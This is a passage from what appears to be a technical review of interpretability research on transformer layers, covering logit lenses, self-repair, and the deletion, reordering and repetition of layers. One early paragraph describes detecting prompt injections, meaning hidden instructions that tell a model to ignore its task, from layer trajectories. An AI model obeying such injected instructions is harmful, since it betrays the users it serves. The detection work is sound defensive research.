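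The remaining reply, the patching experiment, is the strongest, and it does not depend on the lens. It tests the middle of the model on questions with a fixed set of answers. It supports a change of phase there, but does not show whether the common words read from the first layer are the model's own guesses.

### Candidates, evaluation and states without words

The rise of A, B, C and D to the top ranks could come from an internal search, but it could also happen without one. A search assembles candidates and evaluates them before selecting one, and the ranks don't show whether any evaluation takes place. Early layers might detect only that the examples in the prompt all end in a capital letter, which would raise all four letters together. A later layer could then find the correct answer and copy its letter. In between, changes in which letter ranks first could come from the model comparing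 the options, or from small fluctuations among four nearly equal scores. Distinguishing these explanations would require finding a quantity inside the model that scores each option, changing it, and checking whether the choice changes accordingly.

A trajectory can be useful even if it leaves such questions open. Belrose and colleagues looked for unusual trajectories in Pythia 12B to detect prompt injections, which are hidden instructions that tell a model to ignore its task. They detected the injections perfectly or almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. A simpler method that used the state at a single middle layer did as well on most tasks and better on some, so detection did not depend on having the sequence of predictions.

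The more serious problem for finding internal optimization is that a lens cannot express everything in the model's state. Barez and colleagues describe the logit lens as fundamentally correlational, and *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts it for people without technical training, cautions that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token. Most lenses can also express only single tokens. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' examples, the Jacobian lens could show the idea of blackmail only as the fragment "black". A few of its word directions together never reconstructed more than 10% of the variation in the stream. Much of the rest is probably routine processing, such as grammar. But if a model represented candidate plans in a compressed code of its own, as NicholasKees and janus expect a good searcher to do, those plans could be in the remainder and the lens would not show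 them.

Research on a chess network shows what a logit lens can leave out. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the lens to the 15-layer network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. Earlier work had found that this network represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one. The playing strength of the decoded moves rose from 351 Elo at the input to 2268 at the output. Yet each layer's ranking of the legal moves had almost no correlation with the final ranking until the last few layers, and the preferences did not become more concentrated with depth. Correct solutions to puzzles often appeared in the middle of the network, but later layers replaced them with other moves. The lens shows only preferences about the next move, so it cannot show the representations of later moves that were the evidence of look-ahead.

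## Whether later layers correct errors: gradient alignment and self-repair

The correction claim is that layers reduce the errors in the state they receive. Researchers have tested it in two ways. Some compared the updates a model's layers make with the direction that would lower its loss. Others damaged a running model and checked whether later layers compensated.

### Refinement in residual image networks

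The first approach began with image networks, shortly before the transformer existed. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, wanted to explain why removing a layer from a trained residual network usually did little harm. If every layer built new features from the previous layer's features, removing one should ruin the features in all the layers above it. They proposed that these networks instead work in stages. The first block of a stage makes a rough estimate of a set of features and the other blocks refine it, with new features appearing only at the next stage.

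Their formal condition is that each estimate should be right on average. If a_k is the value of a feature after block k, and A is the value it is converging to, then

average over images of (a_k − A) = 0.

They tested this on 5,000 images with a 50-layer network. The average error was close to zero in the first three of the four stages, and the spread of the errors narrowed from block to block. In the last stage, the estimates were too low.

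A was the stage's own final value, so the test involved no outside standard of correctness. The result fits the idea of refinement, but it would also appear if each block added an independent random number with an average of zero. The difference from the final value would average zero, and its spread would narrow with each block because fewer numbers would remain to be added.

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, used the training loss as the standard instead. Let L(h) be the loss that results from applying the final classifier directly to the state h. If a layer adds a small update F, then

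L(h + F) ≈ L(h) + F · ∇L(h).

Here ∇L(h) is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the approximation error grows with the square of the update's size. Applying this at every layer from i onward gives

L(h_final) ≈ L(h(i)) + sum over layers of F_l(h(l)) · ∇L(h(l)).

Training lowers the left-hand side. For a given h(i), the later layers can lower it only by making the sum negative, which means adding updates that point against the gradient. A layer that does this resembles a step of gradient descent, but on the state instead of the weights.

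Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the cosine between update and gradient, which is −1 for opposite directions and 0 for those at right angles. In four networks trained to classify small photographs, the average cosine was negative at every block, most strongly in the higher ones. The higher blocks also made small changes, while the first few blocks in two of the networks made large ones, up to twice the length of the original vector. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that lower blocks mostly learn new representations and higher blocks mostly refine them. They also looked at the last five blocks of a 110-layer network, using images whose classification would flip with a small change in probability. The next block corrected a large share of those that were misclassified.

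### Gradient alignment in Pythia-6.9B

In an appendix to the tuned lens paper, Belrose and colleagues repeated the cosine measurement on the language model Pythia-6.9B. They treated a layer's updates to a whole text as one vector of 8,388,608 numbers (4,096 at each of 2,048 positions). At every layer the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time, though its size never exceeded 0.05. Virtually all the measured cosines fell below −0.0006, compared with only 5% of the cosines between 250 random vectors of the same dimension.

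The alignment is real but describes only a small part of each update. With a cosine of −0.05, the gradient direction accounts for 0.05², or 0.25%, of the update's squared length. That part may still lower the loss considerably if the gradient is steep. The other 99.75% could contain anything, including intermediate results that do not yet affect the next word.

Random vectors are also a weak baseline, because the few highly variable entries of the residual stream can make even unrelated updates and gradients overlap more than random vectors do. A stricter baseline would compare each update with the gradient from a different text. This would also show how much of the alignment comes from updates that are similar for every text.

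Even strong alignment would not show that the model has an objective of its own. The gradient in this test is that of the training loss, which depends on the token that actually comes next, and the model does not have that token when it makes its prediction. No layer can therefore be computing this gradient. (A prompt with solved examples is different, because a model could build a loss of its own from them.)

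A layer can move against the gradient on average just by making likely words more likely. Suppose that 80% of texts continue "the capital of France is" with "Paris", and that the state so far gives "Paris" a probability of 50%. A layer that looks up "Paris" and raises its score, without using the existing prediction, will move against the gradient in 80% of the texts and along it in the rest. Because each measured cosine sums over 2,048 positions, the positions where such an update helps will almost always outweigh those where it hurts. The 95% figure therefore does not mean that the updates help at 95% of tokens.

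Some alignment should appear in any trained residual network, whatever its layers compute. Each term in the expansion above is approximately the change in decoded loss at one layer, so the terms must add up to a negative number if the loss falls from start to end. The test therefore nearly restates the readout claim, and the fixed series for 1/0.6 would score −1 at every step without correcting anything. But the Pythia result also shows alignment at every layer, so the improvement does not come only from the last few.

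One result from the image experiments also suggests the updates need not follow an internal measure of error. Jastrzębski and colleagues found that the loss on training images fell steadily across the top blocks, but the loss on test images rose after the last one. The last block seems more likely to be applying an update fitted to the training labels than measuring the error in each new image.

### How much later layers restore

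Disturbing the model tests for correction more directly. Researchers who ablated parts of language models often found that the output changed less than expected, because changes in later components partly offset the ablation. They call this self-repair, and Balef and colleagues, for instance, cite it as support for iterative inference.

To measure self-repair, researchers first calculate a component's direct effect, which is how much its output raises a token's logit when everything else stays fixed. They then ablate the component and compare the actual change in the logit with the change in the direct effect:

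self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect.

If a component with a direct effect of 0.5 is missing and the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model on 1,209 factual prompts. The researchers ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. In one example, when they ablated the attention module in layer 18, the attention module in layer 20 raised the correct answer's score, or logit, more than it had before. Compensation was strongest when they ablated middle layers, where changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Earlier researchers had suspected that such compensation came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

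Much of the compensation came from MLPs that normally lower the score of the leading token. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention that promoted that token, these MLPs lowered it less. By layer 23 of 32, this effect accounted for almost all the compensation. A toy model shows how such erasure differs from repair. Let the output be x + f, where x is the component to be removed. In erasure, f is always −x, so the output is zero with or without x. In repair, f is zero while x is intact and supplies the missing value when x is removed. The output stays the same in both cases, but only repair requires something that responds to a failure.

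On ordinary text, compensation is less regular. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention module. Self-repair occurred for many heads in the later layers of several models, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes later components restored more than the head had contributed, so removing the head improved the prediction.

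### Normalization, erasure and backups

Part of the compensation needs no response from any component. The final normalization divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter, and the division then makes everything left in the stream count for more. If S and S′ are the factors before and after the ablation, and no other component responds, Rushing and Nanda show that

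change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, less than half the expected drop of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization accounts for roughly 30% of self-repair, though they treat this figure as only indicative.

They traced another part of the self-repair to small sets of neurons that perform erasure. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The neurons involved differ between prompts. In one model, no neuron was among the ten with the strongest self-repair effect on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

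Redundancy explains some of the rest. A standard task gives the model "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and compares the scores of "Mary" and "John". Some attention heads copy "Mary" to the output, and others do so mainly when those heads are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds these backups by measuring how much more a component matters once the main heads are removed. Removing both the main heads and the backups sharply reduced the model's preference for "Mary".

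Rushing and Nanda argue that backup heads make sense under iterative inference. Perhaps an early component signals that a name has to be copied, the first capable head copies it and cancels the signal, and a later head copies it only if the signal is still there. In support, they found that backup heads start copying names when given the state that the main heads normally read. They also found heads that contribute less when their own output is added to their input. Such a mechanism would be closer to correction than erasure is, because the later head would act only when the name had not yet been copied. But it would need only a signal that the name still has to be copied, not a measure of how wrong the current answer is. They also list evidence against the idea. For example, they saw no self-repair for basic heads such as those that attend to the previous token.

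Self-repair through normalization is a side effect of forcing the model into an unnatural state, and Rushing and Nanda warn that other kinds may turn out to be too. But the size of the disturbance cannot explain everything. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared ablations in a vision model with disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to what the ablated block computed, and found that the compensation depended on the block's content.

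*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) splits the whole repair effect on the Mary-and-John task in six Pythia models into weaker suppression of the answer, changes in all other components, and normalization. After ablations that removed about 0.8 logits of direct support for the right name, the three smallest models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, restored more than they had lost. The model with 2.8 billion parameters restored about 46% of the loss, and the two largest restored about 32%.

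Much of the difference came from suppression. Heads that push down the predicted name normally reduced the lead of "Mary" by about 1.1 logits in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest, so damage that weakened this suppression could restore much more of the lead in the smallest model. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues also decoded this lead at each layer. In the four smaller models it rose above its final value and then fell, but in the two largest it peaked at the output. They suggest that small models develop suppression to correct this overshoot. Suppression and overshoot tended to change together during training, but the researchers did not intervene to test the link.

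These results count against the simple view that layers restore a disturbed answer to its proper value. In the model with a billion parameters, the answer's lead ended up 0.23 logits larger than before the damage, as one would expect if the damage had removed something that was suppressing the answer. If self-repair were mainly error correction, one might also expect larger models to be better at it, which these results don't show. The largest model does still have backup responses, since the damage there grew by about 0.30 logits when the researchers prevented selected heads from adjusting. All of these results come from a single task with templated sentences.

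### Compensation in the intact model

Ablation only compares a component's presence with its absence, so it cannot distinguish a backup that switches on from one that was responding all along. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) varied the disturbance gradually. Four language models judged whether statements were true or false, and in each model one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They moved these core neurons step by step from their normal value (λ = +1), through the midpoint (λ = 0), to the value the neurons take on a matching statement with the opposite answer (λ = −1).

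A backup that switches on should do nothing until the core signal becomes weak enough. Instead, the contribution of most later components followed a straight line,

contribution = constant + γλ.

Of 81 neurons and other directions downstream of the core, 68 had a slope γ that differed reliably from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, meaning they opposed the core, and Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights. In one model, a counterweight lowered the correct verdict by 2.1 logits when the core was normal and raised it by 1.1 when the core held the opposite value. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the responses at the settings in between with a typical error of 9% of the response range. A component whose line crosses zero near λ = +1 would look like a dormant backup in an ablation study, although it was responding throughout.

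In these experiments, normalization explained at most 4.5% of the changes examined. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's figure, because deletion reduces the norm of the residual stream, while swapping a neuron's value may not.

A straight line does not rule out error correction, since the shortfall in the reciprocal example also falls in a straight line as the draft rises. But that shortfall reaches zero at the right answer, whereas counterweights keep opposing the core even when the core is right. When the core is wrong, the same opposition happens to favour the correct answer. This is better described as damping, because it does not depend on whether the answer is correct. It may well be useful, for example by keeping the model from becoming overconfident.

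Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related pattern in unmodified models. In five of seven language model families, each layer's update partly reversed the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2 between the two. The pattern was absent early in training and then strengthened. When the researchers scaled a layer's update from zero to double its normal size, the size of the next layer's reversal changed roughly in proportion. GPT-2 shows self-repair but not this pattern, so the two cannot always have the same cause.

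The reversal is also selective. Patrawala and colleagues calculated how the next layer responds to small changes in different directions. Among the directions that made up most of the previous update, one group had responses near −1, which cancels a change completely, and another had responses near 0.5, which strengthens it. Uniform damping would not produce this split. They suggest a "propose-and-reject" process, in which one layer adds candidates and the next removes some of them. At the end of "1,808,202", one layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might use the context to remove the wrong ones.

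That would be a small internal search, but Patrawala and colleagues did not test the idea, and the measurements do not show that the cancelled directions represent wrong candidates. A layer might instead write information that only the next layer needs, which that layer then clears away. Patrawala and colleagues find this puzzling, because any later layer could clear the information and leave it available for longer.

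### What a sharper test would need

A better test of error correction would keep the disturbed state within the range the model normally produces. Ahmad and colleagues come close by taking the core's values from real statements, but combining a true statement with a core value from a false one may still create a state that no text produces. The test would also need to identify the criterion the model uses to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and show that recovery depends on it. Both Ahmad and colleagues and Patrawala and colleagues changed the signal that later components respond to, but neither identified such a criterion and changed it independently.

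On the Mary-and-John task, the criterion is presumably some internal record of which name has appeared twice. An experimenter could raise the draft score of "John" to a level it reaches in other sentences, then use activation patching to replace the record with one that marks "Mary" as the repeated name, which would make "John" the right answer. Layers that correct errors should lower the score of "John" before the patch and stop doing so afterwards, whereas heads that suppress whichever name is leading should lower it both times. Error-correcting layers should also respond the same way whether an attention head or an MLP raised the score, since the error would be the same.

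## Removing, reordering and repeating layers

If every layer improves the same draft, a model should lose little when one layer is removed, moved or repeated, because the other layers do much the same work. Researchers can test this without knowing what any layer computes, by making these changes to a trained model and measuring how much its output changes.

### What the interventions can distinguish

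The results bear on three accounts of what a stack of layers does. In the strongest form of refinement, all layers apply the same operation, which moves a draft toward the answer. In a fixed sequence, the layers perform different steps, and later steps need the results of earlier ones, as with the fraction, swap and division in the reciprocal example. In an ensemble, each layer computes its contribution from the input, nearly independently of the other layers, and the model adds up the contributions. The fixed series for 1/0.6 works this way.

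| Intervention | One shared refining operation | Fixed sequence of steps | Ensemble of contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a layer | Slightly worse draft, whichever layer goes | Failure wherever the model needs that step | Loss of one contribution |
| Swap or shuffle layers | No change | Failure if a step runs before its input is ready | No change |
| Run layers in parallel and average them | The effect of a single step | Failure | All contributions present but too small |
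| Replace layers with copies of one | No change | Failure | One contribution counted many times, others missing |
| Run a layer an extra time | Slightly better draft | Depends on the step | One contribution counted twice |

Replacing several layers with copies of one layer can distinguish refinement from an ensemble, which deleting or swapping layers cannot reliably do. Suppose that five layers each add one unit to the residual stream, all at right angles to each other. Deleting all five leaves the stream √5, or about 2.2, units from its original value. Replacing them with five copies of one of them adds five units in one direction and none in the other four, which leaves the stream √20, or about 4.5, units away. Copying can therefore do more harm than deletion in an ensemble, but it would do no harm if the layers all performed the same refining operation.

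### Deleting and swapping single layers

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also reports deleting each of Pythia-6.9B's 32 layers, one at a time, by passing the layer's input through unchanged. Only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer raised perplexity by a barely visible amount.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, ran a larger study on GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft's Phi models, using a million tokens of text. They deleted one layer at a time and, separately, swapped adjacent layers. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original predictions without retraining, and models with more layers were more robust. Deleting the first layer did more damage, spreading a model's predictions over a huge range of tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia but not in GPT-2.

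In the middle of the stack, swapping two adjacent layers did less harm than deleting one. This suggests a layer can still do useful work when it runs one place early or late, and Lad and colleagues take it as evidence that some operations can run in either order. But swapping neighbours is a mild test, because a step that needs something computed five layers earlier still runs after it.

From these and other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose that language models work in four stages with blurred boundaries:

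- *Detokenization.* The first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention in these layers goes disproportionately to the previous five tokens.
- *Feature engineering.* Up to about the middle of the model, layers build up information about the context. Probes improve quickly here, but the logit lens shows little progress toward a prediction.
- *Prediction ensembling.* From about the midpoint, neurons that promote particular tokens become common, and the decoded prediction starts to approach the final one. These neurons are most numerous about 85% of the way through.
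- *Residual sharpening.* In the last layers, neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber those that promote them. Usually the prediction becomes more confident, but in some Pythia models it becomes less so.

This is a fixed sequence of stages at the scale of the whole model, though each stage could contain refinement or an ensemble. Lad and colleagues support the ensemble idea with an experiment on words ending in "-ing". They trained probes on 32 neurons that promote or suppress this ending, and probes using several neurons predicted it better than probes using one. This is fairly weak evidence, because several partly informative signals will nearly always predict better than a single one, whether or not the model combines them as the probe does.

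Newer models are also robust on average, but their robustness varies more from layer to layer. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, found that deleting layer 17 of the 36-layer Qwen3-8B raised perplexity by 2.5%, while deleting layer 6 raised it by 73.9%. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports a boundary at layer 6 of a 36-layer model. Skipping or repeating a block that spanned the boundary destroyed the model's accuracy, whereas skipping layers beyond layer 25 made little difference.

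### Shuffling the middle and copying one layer

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) altered the whole middle of the 32-layer model Llama 2 7B and left the layers at both ends in place. They skipped the middle layers, reversed them, put them in random order, or gave them all the same input and averaged their outputs. They then tested the model on science questions, common sense, word prediction and grade-school mathematics.

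Performance fell gradually as Sun and colleagues rearranged more layers. Random order did the least damage of the four changes, followed by reverse order, running layers in parallel and skipping them. Running layers in the wrong order therefore worked better than leaving them out. But shuffling would not have harmed a pure ensemble at all, so some layers must depend on others. Sun and colleagues note that a random order, unlike a reversal, keeps some pairs of layers in their original order, which would explain why reversal was worse. Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama 2, while Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to changes of order.

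Running layers in parallel worked better when Sun and colleagues fed the averaged output back through the same layers several times. The best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers. They suggest that some layers contribute only after others have added what they need, as someone who paints wheels might wait until someone else has painted the car. A simpler reason may be that averaging over M layers divides each layer's update by M, and M passes would restore the full amount. The three terms of the fixed series average 0.208, so one parallel pass gives 1.208 and three give 1.624, the usual result, even though no term depends on another.

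In the most informative experiment, Sun and colleagues replaced the middle layers with copies of the center layer. Performance quickly fell to the level of random guessing. This did far more harm than any other change, including skipping the same layers. If the middle layers all applied the same operation, the copies would have changed nothing, so the result is strong evidence against the repetition claim for Llama 2. They found the same in BERT, an older kind of transformer that reads text in both directions.

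However, the size of the damage doesn't measure how different the layers are. Sun and colleagues found that repeated copies of the center layer pushed the stream out of the range that the other layers share, and that its variance grew sharply in the last two layers. Layers with fairly similar functions could produce this effect if each had its own bias and the biases normally cancelled. The experiment also doesn't rule out error correction, because different layers might correct different errors. Newton's rule is safe to repeat because its update shrinks to nothing as the draft approaches the answer, and the experiment does suggest that the center layer lacks this property.

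Copying a single layer over another does much less harm in some models. Garcia tried this in GPT-2 Medium and measured the KL divergence from the original output, which stayed below 0.10 for 98 of the 276 pairs of layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, 27 of the 31 pairs of adjacent layers stayed below 0.05, but in Qwen3-8B no adjacent pair was below 0.10. Garcia suggests that the middle layers of GPT-2 Medium perform roughly the same refinement several times. A low divergence could also mean that both layers do very little.

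Garcia also swapped pairs of layers, so that each ran in the other's place. This never disturbed the output more than copying did. In two Pythia models, the gap between the effects of swapping and copying grew during training. It seems that training can make layers different without making their exact order very important, which would make them more like an ensemble than a repeated operation.

### Repeating a block of layers

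A single refinement step might span several layers, in which case copying one layer would repeat only part of the step. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) reports that running a block of four middle layers a second time, with no further training, improved performance on simple reasoning tasks. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, repeating layers 18 to 22 also gave a net gain. These gains are consistent with the block doing something like a refinement step. But they depend on choosing the right block, and Sun and colleagues found no improvement over the normal model when they repeated layers of Llama 2 two or three times.

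In *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2025) skipped, repeated and rearranged the layers of pretrained models, building a separate sequence for each question without changing any weights. *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* (2026) explains that the search for such sequences used the correct answer and solved many problems the normal pass got wrong.

Using the correct answer to choose the sequence gives the search a large advantage. If each new sequence gave an independent random answer to a question with four options, ten attempts would include the correct answer 94% of the time. Real sequences aren't random guesses, but a fair test of whether extra passes refine an answer still has to choose the sequence without using the correct answer. Later projects train a component to make that choice.

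The best evidence that layers repeat one operation comes from the models that Balef and colleagues studied, which make predictions from tables of data. In the six models they tested, skipping an early layer usually hurt performance most, while skipping a middle or late layer had little or no effect. Repeating certain layers slightly improved two of the models. But swapping layers did more harm than it does in language models, which is hard to reconcile with all the layers doing the same thing.

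Balef and colleagues then trained three small models from scratch. One had six different layers, one had a single layer, and one ran a single layer up to six times. The single layer used once did clearly worse. The repeated layer did almost as well as the six different ones, with about 20% of the parameters, so one operation, applied repeatedly, is enough for these tasks at this scale. This doesn't show that the six-layer model had learned to repeat itself, because two models can reach the same accuracy by different procedures. Balef and colleagues also caution that the experiment was small and that both the six-layer and repeated-layer models fell short of the best tabular models. Models trained to reuse their layers can also be less robust to reordering. In *From Growing to Looping*, swapping blocks of two layers hurt a fully looped language model more than an ordinary one.

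### Ensemble, refinement or small updates

The ensemble explanation predates these experiments. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, applied it to image networks. They wrote out the residual update as a single expression. For two layers it is

h(3) = h(1) + F_1(h(1)) + F_2(h(1) + F_1(h(1))).

Information can pass through each block of layers in a residual network or bypass it, so n blocks give 2^n paths from input to output. Deleting one block removes half the paths. When Veit and colleagues deleted ten blocks from a 54-block network, 2^44 paths remained, about a thousandth of the original number, and the error rate was still only around 20%. Error also rose smoothly as they shuffled more blocks. By contrast, deleting any layer of VGG, an older design with no bypasses, reduced its accuracy to chance.

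Veit and colleagues also found that most of the training signal in a 110-layer network travelled along paths only 10 to 34 layers deep. They concluded that the network behaves like a large collection of shallow networks that barely depend on each other. Lad and colleagues favour a similar explanation for language models.

Every residual network of a given depth has the same number of paths, so the count alone cannot show that a network acts as an ensemble. In the reciprocal example, three steps of adding the shortfall also have eight paths, although each step corrects the draft left by the one before. The paths are not really separate either, because F_2 receives the sum h(1) + F_1(h(1)), and unless F_2 is linear, its output does not split into one part for each path. The evidence for an ensemble has to come from the experiments, but a gradual decline in performance after layers are deleted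 fits refinement too, as Greff and colleagues argued for image networks.

Another possibility is that the layers that can be removed with little damage do little. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, point out that the contributions in a residual network cannot be independent, since each layer reads the sum of those before it. Still, deleting a layer should be fairly harmless if its update is small, whatever the update is for. *Void in Language Models* (2025) describes a proposed reason that deep layers do little, the "curse of depth". Most language models normalize the stream before each layer reads it, but not the running total itself, which can keep growing. Updates from deeper layers then change the total less, and deep layers come close to passing their input through unchanged.

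Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, looked for a quantitative difference between an ensemble and a refinement that follows a smooth path. If each of n layers approximates the same transformation with an independent error, averaging leaves an error proportional to 1/√n. The extra loss depends on the square of the error, so it should fall as 1/n. To see what a smooth path would give, they trained small networks with 6 to 48 layers to imitate one with 128. When all layers of the 128-layer network had the same weights, the extra loss eventually fell as 1/n³, but it fell as 1/n when the layers had different random weights.

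Liu and colleagues then fitted a formula to about 200 results from an earlier study of language models of different sizes. The part of the loss that depended on depth fell as 1/n^1.2, with an uncertainty of 0.3 in the exponent. They also found that the updates from consecutive layers in Pythia models were only weakly correlated, as one would expect if the layers contributed independently, but not if they took small steps along a smooth path. They conclude that averaging is the most likely explanation, but accept that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

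The test is less decisive against refinement in general. The small networks that imitated a smooth process also showed an exponent near 1 before training finished, and Liu and colleagues have to assume that this isn't happening in language models. Refinement also doesn't have to be smooth. Newton's rule makes a large correction and then much smaller ones, so its error would not fall as a fixed power of depth.

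Averaging may also take place only within groups of layers. When Liu and colleagues gave Pythia-12B the phrase "The Space Needle is in downtown" with the landmark's name corrupted, they could recover "Seattle" by restoring single states from a clean run. The states that worked fell into two groups. Earlier layers gathered information about the Space Needle, and later ones used it to produce the city. This pattern is a short, fixed sequence of steps with redundancy inside each step, and it fits the shuffling results and the four stages better than any of the three accounts alone.

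### Abilities that depend on a few layers

Gromov and colleagues tested how many layers a model could lose. They removed the block of layers whose input and output pointed in the most similar directions, then trained the model a little further to repair the damage. On the MMLU exam questions, Llama-2-70B kept most of its score until about half of its 80 layers were gone, then fell abruptly to chance. The same drop came after removing about 35% of the layers in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Loss on ordinary text rose slowly and smoothly through the point where the MMLU score collapsed, so a model can evidently lose a whole ability without a sharp rise in its average loss.

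Performance on mathematics drops much sooner. Gromov and colleagues found that any amount of pruning harmed performance on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Sun and colleagues found that GSM8K was also among the tasks hurt most by reordering layers, and the only one on which performance did not decline gradually when layers ran in parallel. In one of their examples, the model with parallel layers set up the calculation correctly but gave 42 × 3 as 142. They infer that reasoning depends on the order of the layers within a single pass, which would mean that the model does at least some serial computation.

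GSM8K might also be fragile because its solutions are long. A model that gets each token right 99% of the time completes a hundred tokens without a mistake only 37% of the time, so a small amount of damage to every token could ruin the final answer. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, avoided this difficulty by giving models 200 problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checking only the first token of the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, deleting a single layer near the middle could substantially reduce accuracy. Deletion therefore impairs the arithmetic itself. This doesn't prove that the arithmetic is serial, since the missing layer could have held a lookup table. Shuffling the layers on the same one-token problems would test that more directly.

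In the same study, deleting certain single layers of Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen-2.5-7B sharply reduced scores on GSM8K and on programming problems, but the models still wrote fluent text and summarized articles nearly as well as before. Without layer 23, Qwen often failed to close its brackets. Further training only partly repaired the damage from heavier pruning. A pruned Llama model scored 0.9% on GSM8K, and training on solutions written by the original model raised its score to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Models trained to reason at length may be even more fragile. *From LLMs to LRMs* (2026) found that skipping about 20% of the computation in one such model could make it repeat itself incoherently until it reached the length limit.

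These results limit what we can infer about internal optimization from robustness, because an average can hide a large effect on rare inputs. Suppose a model runs an internal search on one token in a thousand, and deleting a certain layer breaks that search, cutting the probability of the right token from 90% to 0.6%. The loss on those tokens rises by about 5, but the average loss rises by only 0.005, which increases perplexity by 0.5%. That is a fifth of the increase Garcia measured for the least important layer of Qwen3-8B. In Garcia's results for GPT-2 Medium, one pair of layers looked nearly interchangeable, with an average divergence of 0.042 over a hundred prompts, but the divergence reached 1.00 on one prompt.

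Arithmetic can escape notice when layers are tested on ordinary text, and so could a search that occupied only three or four layers. To find one, researchers would have to delete and reorder layers on inputs that seem to call for search, and examine the tokens where its result should appear. They would also need to measure how skipping a layer affects all later ones, as *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) does. Even on the right inputs, a search with backup copies in several layers might survive the deletion of any one layer. And a critical layer may have nothing to do with search, because losing a lookup table or a bracket counter can be just as damaging.

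## Whether later layers build on earlier results and harder problems use more depth

Transformers do worse at arithmetic when their layers run in the wrong order, which suggests that they perform at least some steps one after another. If so, a later layer that uses an earlier layer's result should write something different when that result is missing. Problems with more steps should also use more layers, because information moves only from earlier layers to later ones.

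Skipping the first of three steps in the reciprocal example shows how to interpret the first prediction. In the fixed series, the other two layers still add 0.16 and 0.064. With Newton's rule, the second layer adds 0.4 instead of 0.224, and the third adds 0.224 instead of 0.042. In the method that converts, swaps and divides, the swap has no fraction to work on. Dependence between layers can therefore come from either error correction or a sequence of different steps, while independence suggests that the layers make separate contributions that the model adds up.

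A model can sometimes shorten a chain by working on its parts in parallel, which weakens the second prediction. For example, it could combine eight family relations ("the brother of the mother of…") by merging neighbouring pairs to get four, then two, then one. That takes three rounds instead of seven, and doubling the length of the chain adds only one more round.

### Skipping layers in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3

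Csordás, Manning and Potts tested both predictions in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* They worked mainly with the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B and checked the results on other Llama and Qwen models. Most experiments used only ten problems from GSM8K.

They first divided the length of each layer's update by the length of the residual stream it was added to. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, and recovered only in the last few layers. We should expect some decline because the stream grows. If every update had length 1 and was at right angles to all earlier updates, the ratio would fall from 0.22 at layer 21 to 0.16 at layer 41 and 0.11 at layer 80. This decline is gradual, so growth of this kind would not explain a sudden drop.

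The updates also changed direction at about the same depth. For much of the first half, they pointed partly against the stream, which suggests that layers were erasing information. After the middle, they pointed partly along it, strengthening what was already there. Csordás and colleagues caution that this measure misses new information that a layer writes while also erasing or strengthening something else.

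Next, they ran each prompt twice, once normally and once with a layer skipped, and compared what every later layer added:

change at layer l = ‖F_l(h(l)) − F_l(h′(l))‖ / ‖F_l(h(l))‖,

where h′(l) is the stream in the run with the skipped layer. For the fixed series the change is zero at both remaining steps. For Newton's rule it is 0.79 at the second step and 4.4 at the third. The researchers recorded the largest change across all positions and prompts, so that an average would not hide a layer that the model needs only occasionally.

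Skipping a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B considerably changed the updates made by later layers. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, although it affected the final output about as much. The layers in the second half therefore seem to matter to the output without relying much on one another.

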